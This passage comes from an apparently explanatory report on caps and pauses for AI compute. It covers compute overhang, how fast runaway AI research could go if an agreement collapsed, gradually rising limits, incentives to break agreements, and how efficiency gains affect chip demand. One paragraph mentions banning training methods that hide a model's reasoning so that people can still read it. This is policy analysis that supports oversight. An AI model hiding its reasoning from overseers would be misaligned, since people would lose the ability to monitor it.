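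The danger could be greater when AI systems do the research. Plan A would restrict software progress from about 2030 while compute grew roughly 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. Forethought uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times the compute makes runaway AI research five times as fast. On that estimate, an acceleration that would have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. With Gan's assumption about research speed, it would take about five weeks in 2033 or four days in 2040. Neither assumption has been tested under conditions like these.

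Forethought says the compute built up during the pause matters less if catastrophe was almost certain anyway. It matters most if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented runaway progress, because the pause would then have removed that protection.

Forethought leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this approach proved too dangerous, but would be reluctant to destroy chips they had already built. But better algorithms can leak to secret projects more easily than chips can. Extra compute can also be used for safety. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* suggests that countries could ban an efficient method that hides a model's reasoning, then use more compute to reach the same capability with reasoning that people can read.

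### Raising the limit gradually

AI Impacts recommends that cap designers plan what will follow the cap, for example a gradually rising ceiling or safety tests for large runs. In the four-year example, if the limit rose fourfold a year, the largest runs would grow at their old pace again, but the 256-fold backlog would remain because the chip supply would be growing just as fast. Raising the limit 16-fold a year would clear the backlog in four years.

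A limit on the share of compute used for research can have the same effect. In Gan's model, a developer normally uses half its compute to make its models more capable. If it starts a year late with four times the chips, it can follow its original path using an eighth of its compute, leaving the rest for safety research or serving customers. After a four-year delay, it would need 0.2%.

The smaller the permitted share, the more a developer gains by breaking the limit. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that a country six months behind the leader would need 12 months to reach a frozen frontier if it broke an agreement at the start, but less than six months if it broke the agreement two years later. Lifting a cap gradually therefore requires enforcement at least as strong as the original cap did. The AI Futures Project suggests that the United States use a full pause only as a stopgap until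 the government can enforce limits on compute shares, then adjust those limits as it measures what models can do.

### Efficiency and the pressure to end a cap

A gradual schedule also has to withstand political pressure, which better algorithms could increase. After DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models attracted wide attention, Epoch AI argued that efficient training would increase demand for chips, although many people had predicted that it would reduce it. Better methods make a large training run more worthwhile, because the same compute produces a more capable model. They also make AI services cheaper, so customers buy more of them, especially where AI can replace other inputs such as human labour.

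Under a cap, the model a developer is forbidden to train becomes more attractive every year. Growing sales of existing models would also pay for more chips, making the jump larger if the cap ended.

Epoch AI notes that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved rapidly. Efficiency gains therefore did not stop spending from growing, though other causes could explain the growth. Epoch AI also warns against treating this pattern as a law of economics. For example, spending on computers rose to about 1% of US GDP by 2000, then fell as a share of the economy even though computers kept getting better.

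If the models permitted under a cap already do most of what customers want, companies could use efficiency gains to buy fewer chips, which would make both the overhang and the pressure to end the cap smaller. If the permitted models could instead replace workers across much of the economy, demand would keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that spending on computing could rise about 100-fold, from 0.6% of US GDP to roughly the 60% that now goes to labour.

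AI Impacts expects most temporary restrictions to last, partly because a ban leaves the industry with less money and influence to oppose it. A training cap might not weaken the industry in this way, since AI companies could keep earning money from their existing models and use some of it to lobby for repeal.
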